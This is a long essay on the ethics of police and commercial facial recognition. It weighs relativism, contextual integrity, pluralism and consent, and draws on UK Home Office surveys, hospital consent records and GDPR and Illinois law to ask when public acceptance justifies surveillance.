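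Some critics think empathy for other groups is naive because those groups may take advantage of it. Sirin, Valentino and Villalobos (2021), in *Naive or Necessary*, answer that this has not happened often in history, and that people who could understand outsiders gained more from trade and cooperation. That claim is too general to help an officer decide whether a particular man on the watchlist is dangerous. A better reply is that empathy does not require leniency. An officer can understand why a wanted man is frightened, arrest him anyway, and treat him more considerately as a result.

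To test what happens when people imagine both sides, researchers could randomly assign participants to picture a crime victim, someone wrongly stopped, both, or neither. If support for the van among those who pictured both fell between the levels in the two groups that pictured only one person, the two scenarios might just be shifting opinion in opposite directions. If those who pictured both also asked for more safeguards than any other group, imagining both people would have led them to look for rules that protect both.

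### Who writes the scenario?

Whoever writes a scenario decides who appears in it. In Google's story about rain, participants can play Beeland's farmers, who are losing their bees, but the list of roles includes no farmer from Dryland, which had suffered years of drought. The instructions also suggest what each character might emphasise. This choice of roles makes it easier to reach the conclusion in the facilitators' notes, which call the company's failure to involve the people affected "problematic". Wilson similarly warns that the stories people write depend strongly on the prompts they receive.

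Facilitators can correct some of this. Keeling and colleagues point out that different combinations of roles bring out different ethical considerations, and they suggest asking participants whether real people in those roles would have raised other points. In a workshop on the camera outside the mosque, one group could play worshippers who want protection and another could play worshippers who fear that the police suspect them.

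But officers or engineers who play worshippers can use only what they already know or assume about them. Talking to actual worshippers might reveal concerns they had not thought of. Wilson, for example, had asked people directly about surveillance in her earlier research, but conversations with her informants persuaded her to leave the words "surveillance" and "privacy" out of the new prompts, partly because Chinese has no exact equivalent for them. The usual Chinese translation of "privacy" suggests secrecy more strongly, so a wish for privacy could sound like a wish to hide something.

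## Does wide acceptance make surveillance right?

Most people in England and Wales support police facial recognition, and most people in China say they support social credit systems. These opinions do not show that either practice is right, or even that it is right for the people who support it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes descriptive relativism from metaethical relativism. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, which surveys and anthropology can test. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to some group's standards. If metaethical relativism is correct, "it is wrong to display jaywalkers' names and faces on a roadside screen" could be true in Germany and false in China.

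### Can disagreement show that both sides are right?

The usual route from the first claim to the second is the argument from disagreement, which Ryan (2003), in *Moral Relativism and the Argument from Disagreement*, calls "as old as the hills". Applied to the roadside screens, it goes like this:

1. People in China and Europe disagree about whether the screens are acceptable.
2. No evidence or reasoning could settle the disagreement.
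3. If nothing could settle a moral disagreement, each side's judgment is true only relative to its own society.
4. Therefore the screens are acceptable relative to China and unacceptable relative to Europe.

Surveys support only the first premise, that cultures judge surveillance differently. People in China were much more accepting of public shaming than Europeans were, but disagreement alone does not make both sides right. Doctors once disagreed about whether washing their hands prevented infection, and those who denied it were wrong.

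The second premise is doubtful because some of the disagreement is about facts. Chinese respondents had more faith than Europeans in the AI cameras' abilities. Learning about repression changed Chinese students' views of social credit, so information can alter at least some of these judgments.

An invented example shows the difference between factual and moral disagreement. Ann and Ben both think a facial recognition van is justified if it leads to at least ten arrests for serious crimes for each innocent person stopped. Ann believes the real figure is 20 and Ben believes it is five, so they reach opposite verdicts, but police records could settle their disagreement. Carla and Dev both believe the figure is 20, but Carla requires ten and Dev requires 50. They disagree about how many arrests would justify the van, which police records cannot settle. Most surveys ask only for the verdict, so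 researchers cannot tell which kind of disagreement they have found.

The third premise also needs support. A question that nobody can settle might still have a right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, philosophers have used disagreement to argue for several rival theories, including nihilism, which denies that there are moral truths. Some have even used it to defend objective moral truth.

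### Relativism

Relativists have better arguments than this one. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that what people ought to do depends on agreements they have implicitly made with one another. Different societies make different agreements. If Höök was right that Swedes expect the law to protect their privacy and Americans do not, a university that films a plaza without telling anyone breaks such an agreement in Stockholm but may not break one in Seattle.

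Relativism can also check arrogance, such as Europeans' long-held assumption that their values were superior to everyone else's. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes a related argument, that relativism promotes tolerance by encouraging people to understand other cultures on their own terms. But most philosophers deny that tolerance follows from relativism. If all values are relative, the value of tolerance is too. Tolerating a government that watches its citizens is also different from tolerating the citizens themselves.

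Relativists must also decide which group's standards count. A young Londoner belongs to a generation, a city, a country and perhaps a religion, and these groups may judge the van differently. The police must still either park it or not. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to say both sides of a moral dispute could be right when the two sides come from very different cultures. This may be why relativism seems more natural in a disagreement with people in China than in one with the neighbours.

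Relativists also cannot simply equate what is right with what is popular. If majority opinion decided what is right, America's number-plate cameras would have gone from right to wrong within a year, even if the police had used them in the same way throughout. Relativists can avoid this result by appealing to a society's deeper traditions and convictions, but then a poll cannot settle what is right, even for the society that answered it.

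### Universal rights and human dignity

Supporters of universal rights worry that a majority might be willing to sacrifice other people's rights. If 95% of a town accepts a watchlist camera outside its only mosque, most of them lose no privacy, because they never go there. The United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with anyone's privacy and makes no exception for interference that most people support.

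Societies may also agree more than relativists assume. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucius's *Analects* and in Buddhist texts, and Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have argued that all societies share a minimal morality. Some apparent disagreement may be mistranslation. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that if people in another society seem to have mostly false beliefs about trees, we have probably mistranslated their word for "tree". The usual Chinese word for privacy suggests secrecy, so a Chinese speaker who seems to reject privacy may only be rejecting secrecy.

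But a universal right leaves much undecided. For example, two judges who accept it could disagree about whether scanning thousands of shoppers to find one burglar is "arbitrary".

People who defend the right to privacy disagree about its basis. Many appeal to autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. Mladin (2023), in *Data and Dignity*, objects that young children and people in deep comas lack this ability but have as much dignity as anyone else. Writing for Theos, a Christian think tank, Mladin bases dignity on the belief that God created every person in his image. On this account, people are physical creatures who can act for themselves and flourish in relationships of trust, and they need privacy mainly because intimacy depends on it. Mladin therefore values a home more for raising a family and welcoming friends than for shutting others out.

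Mladin describes protecting privacy as a form of love for one's neighbour. On this view, a shopper with nothing to fear from the van should ask what the system does to more vulnerable people. If that is right, the comfort of people at little risk is poor evidence that the van is justified, and readers can accept this without sharing the theology. But someone could also want a camera out of love for a neighbour who has been attacked, so the principle alone does not determine whether the van is justified.

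### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy means information flows in ways that suit the setting, so it does not require secrecy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of patients, who expect to tell a doctor about their health but not their salary. Public places also have norms about sharing information, so walking down a street does not mean that "anything goes".

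Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes these norms by asking who sends and receives the information and whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it passes between them. The van changes all of these:

| | Constable on foot | Facial recognition van |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | One officer | A police computer, and officers if it finds a match |
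| Kind of information | The appearance of people the officer happens to notice | A numerical template of each face |
| Conditions | People can usually see the officer looking | Signs warn people, who must avoid the cameras if they do not want a scan |

A change is not automatically wrong. Nissenbaum would first compare who gains and who loses from the old and new arrangements, then consider general values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the setting. Secret ballots, for example, protect voters from intimidation, but they also protect democracy, which depends on people voting as they really wish. Scanning faces at a protest might defeat the purpose of protesting, even if the police never misused the scans.

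Public opinion matters in this theory because people's expectations help reveal the norms. But Nissenbaum accepts that not every expectation deserves to be met. In an earlier article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, she concluded that public surveillance violates the norms and "constitutes injustice and even tyranny".

That verdict is harder to defend for an ordinary street than for a clinic or a polling station. Nissenbaum acknowledges that explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday information flows, and that a shopping mall has fewer such norms than a court or a hospital. People also use a shopping street for many purposes. A shopkeeper who thinks it is mainly for safe trade and a teenager who thinks it is for meeting friends unobserved could apply the same test to the van and reach different conclusions.

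### Pluralism

Pluralists hold that safety, privacy and equality all matter, but that reasonable people can rank them differently. Suppose robberies increase near a station. A resident who puts safety first might want the van there every week. Someone who puts privacy first might accept it only when the police are looking for a particular violent offender. A third resident, most concerned about equality, might accept either plan if innocent people of every ethnicity faced the same risk of being stopped. All three positions are reasonable, but none of these residents should accept an officer using the system to follow his former wife.

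This fits the survey evidence better than the idea that each group has its own morality. Many respondents to the Home Office survey expected both good and harm from facial recognition, so they probably feel the conflict between these values themselves. In *An Ethics for the New (and Old) Surveillance*, the sociologist Gary Marx likewise observes that people often disagree about how much weight conflicting values deserve without rejecting any of them.

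Pluralism also gives acceptance a limited role. If several rankings are reasonable, the public's preference is a good reason to choose one of them, but a majority cannot make an unreasonable ranking reasonable. It is hard to decide which rankings are reasonable. A pluralist who includes almost all of them ends up close to relativism, while one who includes very few may just be imposing a personal ranking on everyone else.

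### Gary Marx's questions

Marx offers a more practical way to judge surveillance. He asks a long series of questions, from how an organisation decides to adopt a method to what finally happens to the data. The table applies some of them to the van:

| Marx's question, in brief | A possible application |
|---|---|
| Would the watchers agree to be watched? | Would senior officers let a van scan them on their way to work, to look for police under investigation? |
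| Is there a better means? | Would more patrols or retrospective searches catch the same people? |
| Are the means in proportion to the goal? | Are the police looking for a murderer or for someone with an unpaid fine? |
| Do people in similar situations receive equal treatment? | Would the police also send the van to a rich area with the same crime rate? |
| Can people challenge mistakes and obtain redress? | Can someone find out why the van flagged them and have an error corrected? |
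| Could the organisation easily give the method up? | Would a force that had spent millions on vans admit that they did not work? |

Marx warns against adding up the answers to reach a verdict, because some questions matter more than others in a particular case. He asks whether officials consulted the people affected, but not how many of them approve.

These questions depend partly on public opinion. Marx chose them to identify what would make an average person object to a practice, drew on expectations he considers widespread in American culture, and intended them for democracies in normal times. But people can still use them to test a particular opinion against their own principles. For example, an officer who supports the van but would refuse to walk past one on the way to work has found an inconsistency. Marx also accepts that cultures define harm differently, but calls it a "moral cop-out"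 to conclude that no standard of harm can apply to all of them.

### When is acceptance weak evidence?

Wide acceptance is still some evidence in favor of surveillance. People know their own streets and fears better than officials do, and if thousands of them independently reach the same view, they may well have noticed something important. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all relied on the same misleading news, or if they have lowered their expectations to match what they think they can get.

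Philosophers call it "adaptive preference" when people come to want less because they expect less. Someone who grew up on an estate full of cameras might not mind them because walking home unwatched has never seemed possible. But adapting to circumstances can also be sensible. Some older people accepted cameras at home because the alternative was a care home. Their choice is good evidence that they preferred the camera to the care home, but not that these should have been their only options.

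People who are resigned to surveillance, by contrast, still mind it. *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (Dencik and Cable, 2017) draws on focus groups with 52 people in Britain in 2015 and interviews with 11 political activists about Snowden's revelations. The focus groups generally knew little about the leaks. Many participants worried about their privacy but felt they could do nothing. "Get used to it, I guess," one said. A young Muslim woman had been afraid to search online for ISIS when it was in the news, in case the authorities drew the wrong conclusion. Even activists who opposed mass surveillance tended to leave the issue to digital rights specialists.

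Dencik and Cable call this condition "surveillance realism". They adapted the term from the writer Mark Fisher, who argued that people can recognise capitalism's faults and still be unable to imagine an alternative. In their view, Britain's muted response to Snowden's leaks reflected resignation rather than consent.

Their interviews are good evidence that some people were resigned, but cannot show how many. Other participants thought surveillance was justified to prevent terrorism, and Dencik and Cable treat such justifications as part of how surveillance becomes normal. This makes the theory hard to disprove, because they could count even sincere support as evidence for it. *Surveillance Culture* (Lyon, 2017) explains people's compliance by familiarity, fear and fun. It adds that many people choose to take part in surveillance, for example by fitting a dashboard camera or looking up strangers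 on social media. Lyon also cites an American survey in which 30% of adults had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, so many people did not feel entirely powerless.

Technology may also change the values people use to judge it. In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) gives the example of glass office doors, which lead staff to expect openness, value privacy less and behave as if someone were watching. If street cameras have a similar effect, people will judge them partly by standards the cameras helped create.

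New technology can also make people think harder about their values. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, and found people working out new meanings of privacy. When another company released camera glasses, a writer for the Prindle Institute expected fewer objections, but wondered whether people would have good reasons for objecting less or had just become comfortable with being monitored.

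The difference also matters in law. American courts ask whether someone had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Marx argues that "reasonable" should refer to what society considers appropriate, not to what people can expect once they know what the technology can do. Otherwise, the police could weaken the right just by announcing that they scan everybody.

A change of values can be reasonable. Someone who opposed the van might come to support it after a year of accurate matches and fewer robberies, which they would have considered good reasons before it arrived. If they have just stopped noticing the van, their acceptance adds nothing to the case for it. There is little sign so far that people in Britain are becoming more accepting through habit, since they were about as comfortable with police facial recognition in 2026 as in 2020.

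### Is it paternalistic to discount what people say?

A pensioner who wants the van on her high street may resent an academic who tells her that she has just got used to being watched. Academics may also be quicker to look for hidden causes behind opinions they dislike. Maineri and colleagues may have done this when they doubted whether less educated people recognise the risks.

One reply is that paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Refusing to treat the pensioner's answer as proof that the van is right does not interfere with any choice of hers, and the van also scans people who disagree with her. This reply is only partly successful. If a council removed the van because it thought that residents who wanted it did not know their own minds, it would be overriding them. To justify that, it would need evidence of distortion that does not depend on disagreeing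 with their answers. Fear of answering frankly, as in some Chinese surveys, would be one such sign. Researchers could look for others:

| Possible distortion | Test | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Give a random half of respondents the relevant facts and see whether their support falls | The facts were one-sided |
| Resignation | Offer a less intrusive way to achieve the same safety and see whether supporters switch | People chose the alternative for its novelty |
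| Lowered expectations | Turn the cameras off for several months, then ask again | Crime changed during those months |
| Hidden discomfort | See whether people who say they accept the cameras avoid them or censor themselves | People avoided the area for another reason |

Asking people about an alternative would reveal resignation more easily than adaptive preferences, because people who no longer want privacy may see no reason to switch. The third test therefore lets them experience a street without cameras before they answer.

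Most people in Britain support police use of facial recognition, and the available evidence gives some reason to question their view but not enough to dismiss it. Few people feel well informed about how the police use the technology, and some might avoid an area where they knew it was operating. But supporters can be right even if they know little about it, and the Home Office has not reported how many of the people who might stay away are supporters.

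Critics should apply the same tests to opposition as to support. If they discount uninformed support, they should also discount objections that rest only on outdated error rates.

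## What can consent mean when people are watched in public?

Consent, unlike support for a policy, has to come from the person concerned. It counts only if that person is told what will happen, understands it, can refuse without serious consequences, and can withdraw later. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

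### From a phone to a street

The conditions become harder to meet as a camera covers more people:

| Condition | Unlocking a phone | Camera in a hospital room | Face matching in a shop | Police van in a street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Set-up screens explain the feature | A form describes the camera and its uses | A sign may mention cameras but not face matching | Signs warn pedestrians as they approach |
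| Understanding | Owners see what it does, if not where the phone stores the template | A patient in pain may not take in the form | Shoppers may not know who else receives a match | Few people know much about how the police use it |
| Freedom to refuse | Type a passcode instead | Decline and receive the same care | Shop elsewhere | Take another route |
| Ability to withdraw | Delete the template | Ask staff to turn the camera off | Leave, but only after the scan | Leave, but only after the scan |

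The phone comes closest to meeting all four, but the same kind of scan can fail to meet them if someone else requires it. Ius Laboris, a network of employment lawyers, notes that consent to a biometric check is free only if people have an alternative. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a school that used facial recognition to register attendance in one class. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, reports that the authority ruled the consent invalid because the school had so much more power than its students.

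A hospital can give patients a real choice about being watched, since each patient stays in one room and staff can turn off the camera there. It is harder to ensure that patients understand what they are agreeing to, especially if they arrive in an ambulance. Nurses and visitors may also be in view, and the patient cannot consent for them.

In a shop, nearly everyone the camera scans is a bystander. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, describes a similar case in *Video devices & data protection* (2026). A hotel uses facial recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the camera has to scan every guest to find them, so the hotel needs every guest's consent.

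Asking for consent would also defeat the purpose of a shop's system for spotting known thieves, because the thieves would refuse. The shop therefore needs some other justification for the system, as do police looking for wanted people from a van.

Consent also requires information, and many pedestrians will probably first learn about the van from the sign beside it. Among people who knew that the police used facial recognition, only 11% had seen or heard about its use in their own area, according to the Home Office, though some lived in places where the police did not use it.

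### When the only way to refuse is to stay away

Signs are still worth having, because they let people ask questions, complain or choose another route. In a 2024 survey of 2,006 Australians, reported by FindBiometrics, 89% wanted to know each time facial recognition was in use in a public space, and 2% thought it unnecessary to tell them.

But walking past a sign does not show that someone consents. One pedestrian may read it and be happy to take part, while another objects but is late for work. Both walk past the van, so the police cannot tell which one agreed. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) states that entering a marked area is not by itself the clear affirmative act that consent requires. Some people on the Seattle campus would have seen a violation of privacy even with a large sign in place.

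Going somewhere can count as accepting its conditions if the owner may keep people out and nobody needs to go there. A visitor to a private casino, for example, can hardly complain about cameras announced at the door. But the police do not own the street, and pedestrians already have a right to use it. If they have to stay away to avoid being watched, that is a penalty for refusing, and a much heavier one for a resident than for a tourist. A shop falls in between. It can set conditions of entry, but customers have little choice if it is the only chemist in town or if every supermarket sets the same conditions.

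The Home Office asked people what they would do if they knew that the police were using live facial recognition in a public area:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| It would make no difference | 67% |
| Consider avoiding the area or spending less time there | 17% |
| Avoid it completely | 4% |
| Be more willing to go there | 8% |
| Unsure | 5% |

Some of the 67% may object but have no other convenient route, so they can't all be counted as consenting. The 21% who might avoid the area didn't all oppose the technology either. Only 12% of respondents considered live scanning for suspects never acceptable or were unsure, so at least about 9% must have thought it sometimes acceptable and still said they might stay away. They may have approved of the van somewhere else, or taken it as a sign that the area was dangerous.

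Ethnic minorities, younger people and graduates were among the groups more likely to say they might stay away from the street, while people aged 55 and over and those without qualifications were more likely to feel encouraged to go. The street could therefore stay just as busy while some groups used it less. But people were predicting their own behaviour, and they may act differently when they need to buy something.

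### What patients sign

Hospitals can ask each patient for consent, which makes them a good place to study how much can be learned from a record of consent. Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, analysed the records of 9,522 patients at an American hospital between January 2025 and February 2026. The cameras and sensors in patients' rooms were meant to monitor movement, detect hazards and let staff provide care remotely, not to assist policing.

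The form said that taking part was optional, that refusing would not affect care and that patients could change their minds. The system enabled monitoring only if the records showed consent, so a refusal had a real effect. Overall, 95.8% consented, 1.9% refused or later withdrew, and 2.2% had no consent on record, for example because staff could not obtain it. The last column below leaves out this final group:

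| Patients | Consented | Refused or withdrew | No consent on record | Consented, among those with a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 95.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 97.9% |
| Men | 96.1% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 98.2% |
| White | 96.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 98.2% |
| Black | 94.2% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 96.2% |
| Aged 18 to 44 | 95.0% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 96.7% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 95.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 97.7% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 96.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 98.4% |
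| Aged 75 and over | 95.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 98.7% |

After adjusting for age and gender, Godsey and colleagues found that Black patients' odds of consenting were 0.66 times those of White patients. The gap in consent was only about two percentage points, but Black patients refused more than twice as often. The researchers had no information about income, education or past treatment by hospitals, so they could not explain these differences. Gender made no significant difference after they adjusted for age and race.

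The result for age depended on how missing consent was counted. When it counted as a failure to accept, the odds of consenting did not rise or fall steadily with age, and patients aged 75 and over had lower odds than those aged 65 to 74. Among patients who made a decision, older people were more likely to consent. Some of the oldest patients may have given no consent because they were too ill or confused to answer, not because they didn't want a camera.

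Some of the 96% of patients who consented to the cameras may not have liked them. Hospital staff usually presented the form at registration, as part of routine admission. As Godsey and colleagues acknowledge, patients may have signed out of politeness, without paying attention, or because they feared worse care if they refused, even though the form assured them otherwise. The form also covered education and the development of technology, sometimes by outside companies. A patient who wanted help after a fall but did not want to help a company build products might have signed anyway.

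Few patients withdrew their consent, but this does not show that the rest still approved. Consent carried over to later hospital stays unless the patient cancelled it, and some may have forgotten it was still in force. The hospital could learn more by asking patients, a day after they consented, what they had agreed to and whether they would agree again.

### Consent and its alternatives in law

The GDPR lets organisations process personal data on several grounds, and consent is rarely the right one for video surveillance. The EDPB confirmed in April 2026 that a business will usually rely on a "legitimate interest" instead. The business must have a real and specific interest, such as preventing theft from a warehouse, it must need the camera for that purpose, and people's rights must not outweigh its interest. Public bodies usually rely on their official duties.

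Facial recognition must meet a stricter standard because the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive. A private company usually needs explicit consent from everyone it scans, and it cannot argue that people made their faces public by walking past. But when the police process data to investigate crime, a separate EU directive applies. It requires them to have a legal basis for the scan, but not each pedestrian's consent.

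The EU may soon reduce the role of consent further. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* describes a proposed exception for biometric identity checks in which the data stay under the person's sole control, which could cover unlocking a phone. The law would then no longer require consent where it works best, presumably because the risk to others is so low. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that an official opinion supported the idea but recommended that organisations use less intrusive checks where reasonable. Another proposed exception would allow the use of sensitive data to develop and run AI systems, subject to safeguards.

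Neither exception is law yet. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

Illinois relies more heavily on consent. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry, why, and for how long. The company must also get a written release, and people can sue if it does not. A 2024 amendment allows electronic signatures and stops repeated scans of one person by the same method from multiplying the damages. A shop could hardly get a signature from everyone who walked in, so the law almost bans face matching at the door in practice.

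The act is weaker in other settings. It allows employers to require workers to sign a release as a condition of employment, which would usually fail the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given. It also exempts government agencies, so the police in Chicago do not need a release from the people they scan.

### Can anyone consent to facial surveillance?

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog think these laws rely too much on consent. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), they argue that nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance. They build on the legal scholar Nancy Kim's theory of when people can consent, which takes account of the limits of human decision-making.

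They argue, in part, that individuals cannot know the risks. Someone who agrees to a scan today cannot tell who will hold the template in ten years or what a future government will do with it. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, adds that facial recognition makes it possible to combine video from many places into a detailed psychological profile. Offering a choice may not solve this problem. Hartzog and Selinger (2019), in *Why You Can’t Really Consent to Facebook’s Facial Recognition*, gave Facebook some credit for letting users decide, but considered the offer too tainted for anyone to truly consent.

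They also argue that individual decisions cannot protect a collective interest in obscurity, the protection people have when they are hard to identify or find. A woman at a protest depends on obscurity even if everyone around her has agreed to be scanned. If enough people agree, cameras may become so common that refusing no longer protects her. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog also worries that harmless uses could lead people to accept more dangerous ones.

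The claim about unknown risks seems too broad. Patients consent to trials of drugs whose long-term effects nobody knows, as long as doctors explain what they do know. Similarly, a traveller can understand an airport gate that compares her face with her boarding pass and then deletes the scan. She knows less about what will happen if her face enters a permanent police database.

The collective argument is stronger, but it does not show that her consent is invalid. A person can validly agree to buy a car even though its fumes will harm others, and that harm is a reason to regulate cars. In the same way, a traveller's consent could be valid and still not be enough to justify the system. Selinger and Hartzog still have a good case against relying on consent in the street, but a weaker one when a phone scans only its owner.

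They could answer that the phone helps make the street camera seem normal. People in Britain have not become noticeably more comfortable with police use since 2020, but six years may be too short for a gradual change to show.

### Policing by consent

If the interest at stake is collective, perhaps people should decide together whether to consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "collective consent assemblies" for online data, partly because information about one person often involves others. British policing has a much older version of this idea, "policing by consent", which the Home Office cites when it presents its facial recognition survey as a way to understand public attitudes.

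"Policing by consent" refers to principles that appeared in instructions to every new London police officer from 1829, according to the government's *Definition of policing by consent* (2012). People often credit them to Robert Peel, who founded the force, but the government found no evidence of a link and thought the force's first two commissioners probably wrote them. On this view, police power depends on public approval. An individual cannot withdraw consent from the police any more than from a law. *Policing by Consent*, by Abolitionist Futures, a group critical of the police, points out that some people are plainly not happy to be policed.

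This is collective authorisation rather than consent in the ordinary sense. Democracies often use it, for example to tax people who voted against the tax. It can be legitimate without each person's agreement, but versions of the same four conditions still make sense. The public should know about the technology, understand it, be able to reject it and be able to reverse the decision. A survey alone meets none of these conditions. Only a quarter of the Home Office's respondents had heard at least a fair amount about police facial recognition, and their answers could not have stopped the police from deploying it.

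The 1829 principles tell officers to win public favour by serving the law impartially, "not by pandering to public opinion", so even under them a high approval rating is not enough.

### Can a majority consent for a minority?

A national majority can hide what a minority thinks. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 900 belong to the majority and 100 to a minority whose members face more wrongful stops. If 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority support the cameras, overall support is 66%, and it would still be 63% if every member of the minority objected.

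People may also approve of cameras mainly for other people's streets. In the Home Office survey, 79% called live facial recognition always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. The Home Office has not reported whether residents of high-crime areas agree. They may want the cameras more than others do because they are more likely to be victims, or they may resent being scanned every time they go home.

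About 75% of Black Londoners supported the technology in 2022-23. The London mayor's question had a favourable introduction, but this level of support still suggests that many people at greater risk of a wrongful stop also want the protection. Objection should therefore not be assumed from membership of a minority group.

Requiring a majority within each affected group would be fairer than relying on the overall total, but young Black men whom the police often stop could still be outvoted by older Black residents whom they rarely stop. Splitting the groups further would not solve this, because each smaller group would also contain dissenters. If every person counted as a separate group, every pedestrian would have a veto, and the police could not use the van at all.

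A majority can authorise a system for everyone, but it cannot consent on someone else's behalf. Its authority is strongest when its own members face the same risks as the people they outvote. When the risk falls mostly on a minority, that minority's support is much better evidence that the system is fair than broad support among people the police seldom stop.

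## What rules could people who disagree accept?

Nearly two-thirds of people in Britain said live facial recognition was "usually" or "sometimes" acceptable when the Home Office described a police van scanning a crowd for suspects, while 24% chose "always" and 8% chose "never". Much of the disagreement is therefore about when and where the police should use it and whom they should look for, and rules can deal with those questions.

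### Acceptance by purpose and place

In the Home Office survey, acceptance varied with the type of search and its purpose:

| Police use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a database after a crime | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| Scanning a crowd for vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Scanning a crowd for suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Checking the face of someone an officer has stopped | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

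The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) concluded that there was "no unconditional support" for police use of the technology. This was true of most people, but about a quarter of the Home Office's respondents set no conditions on scanning for suspects.

Respondents also chose the places where live recognition would be acceptable:

| Place | Acceptable |
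|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Riots | 79% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Large sporting events | 68% |
| Protests | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Festivals and carnivals | 55% |
| Public parks | 45% |
| Hospitals | 44% |
| Schools | 38% |
| Areas around places of worship | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

Only 3% rejected all of them. People seem to accept scanning where they expect danger or already go through security, and to resist it where they live, learn and worship. A city could base a rule on that pattern, allowing the van at the station but not in a residential street.

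Permitting every use that a majority in the table accepted would be risky. Most people accepted live recognition at protests, although the cameras might frighten some protesters away. They may have been thinking of police looking for a wanted man in the crowd, not recording who attended. In an American survey about number-plate readers, only 17.7% accepted using them "to monitor protests". The countries and technologies differ, but the American question also made the protest itself the target.

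Acceptance also depended on the offence. Respondents were most willing to accept live recognition for terrorism, murder and sexual violence, though a majority accepted it even for fraud and antisocial behaviour.

### Would opponents make an exception for murder?

Many of the technology's firmest critics made exceptions too. The Home Office looked separately at the 306 people who had said that scanning for suspects was never acceptable. When they saw a list of offences, 54% accepted it for murder, 52% for terrorism and 49% for sexual violence. Acceptance fell to 39% for violence causing injury and 34% for stalking and harassment. Only 30% rejected it for every offence, and another 7% were unsure.

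This could be a real basis for agreement. The original question mentioned "a suspect" without naming a crime, so someone who imagined the police looking for shoplifters could have answered "never" and then sincerely made an exception for murderers. The answers also varied with the seriousness of the crime, which would not have happened if people had ticked boxes at random.

But vivid examples would produce the same pattern, because the most serious crimes are also the most frightening. The question asked for which offences live recognition "would be acceptable", which encourages people to pick some. It also named the crime without mentioning the innocent people the van would scan to find the murderer. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the police would scan 100,000 passers-by for each murder suspect they found. If opponents still made the exception, the exception would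 be a better basis for a rule.

A rule that shortened facial recognition watchlists would meet some objections but not others. Suppose the Metropolitan Police cut its watchlist from 17,000 people to 200 murder suspects. The software would make 85 times fewer comparisons, and if false alerts fell in proportion, the ten that the force reported in a year would become about one every eight or nine years. The police would also find far fewer wanted people. Cameras on the police van would still scan every passer-by, so a shorter list would do little for someone who objects to the scan itself.

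### Better safeguards or better technology?

The American survey is the National Policing Institute's September 2026 poll, taken at the height of the backlash against plate readers. The institute works with police departments and names no outside funder in its summary of the results. According to Police1's *Survey* (2026), 54% of respondents opposed police use of plate readers, but nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. At least one respondent in eight must therefore have held both views. Some may have wanted no more cameras than their town already had, while others may have wanted to try reforming the programmes before abandoning them.

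As in Britain, purpose mattered a great deal. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that 88.3% accepted using the cameras to find missing or abducted children. Asked what would most raise their confidence, 41.8% chose independent external audits. Respondents also favoured documented reasons for each search, public reports and short limits on keeping data. 57.5% said their support would increase if their police department adopted the safeguards they had picked, while 2.9% said it would fall. This means at least a fifth of the opponents must have said their support would increase.

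It is less clear how many would become supporters, because some may only move from strong to mild opposition. People may also predict their own reactions badly, especially just after choosing the safeguards they like best. The institute contrasts the 57.5% with the effect of one-sided but accurate messages, which shifted policy preferences by only 3.0 points in one direction and 4.4 in the other. That comparison unfairly favours safeguards, because the 57.5% is based on people's forecasts of their own reactions, while the message effects are changes in their actual answers. A fairer test would tell a random half of respondents that their department already had independent audits, then ask everyone whether they supported the cameras.

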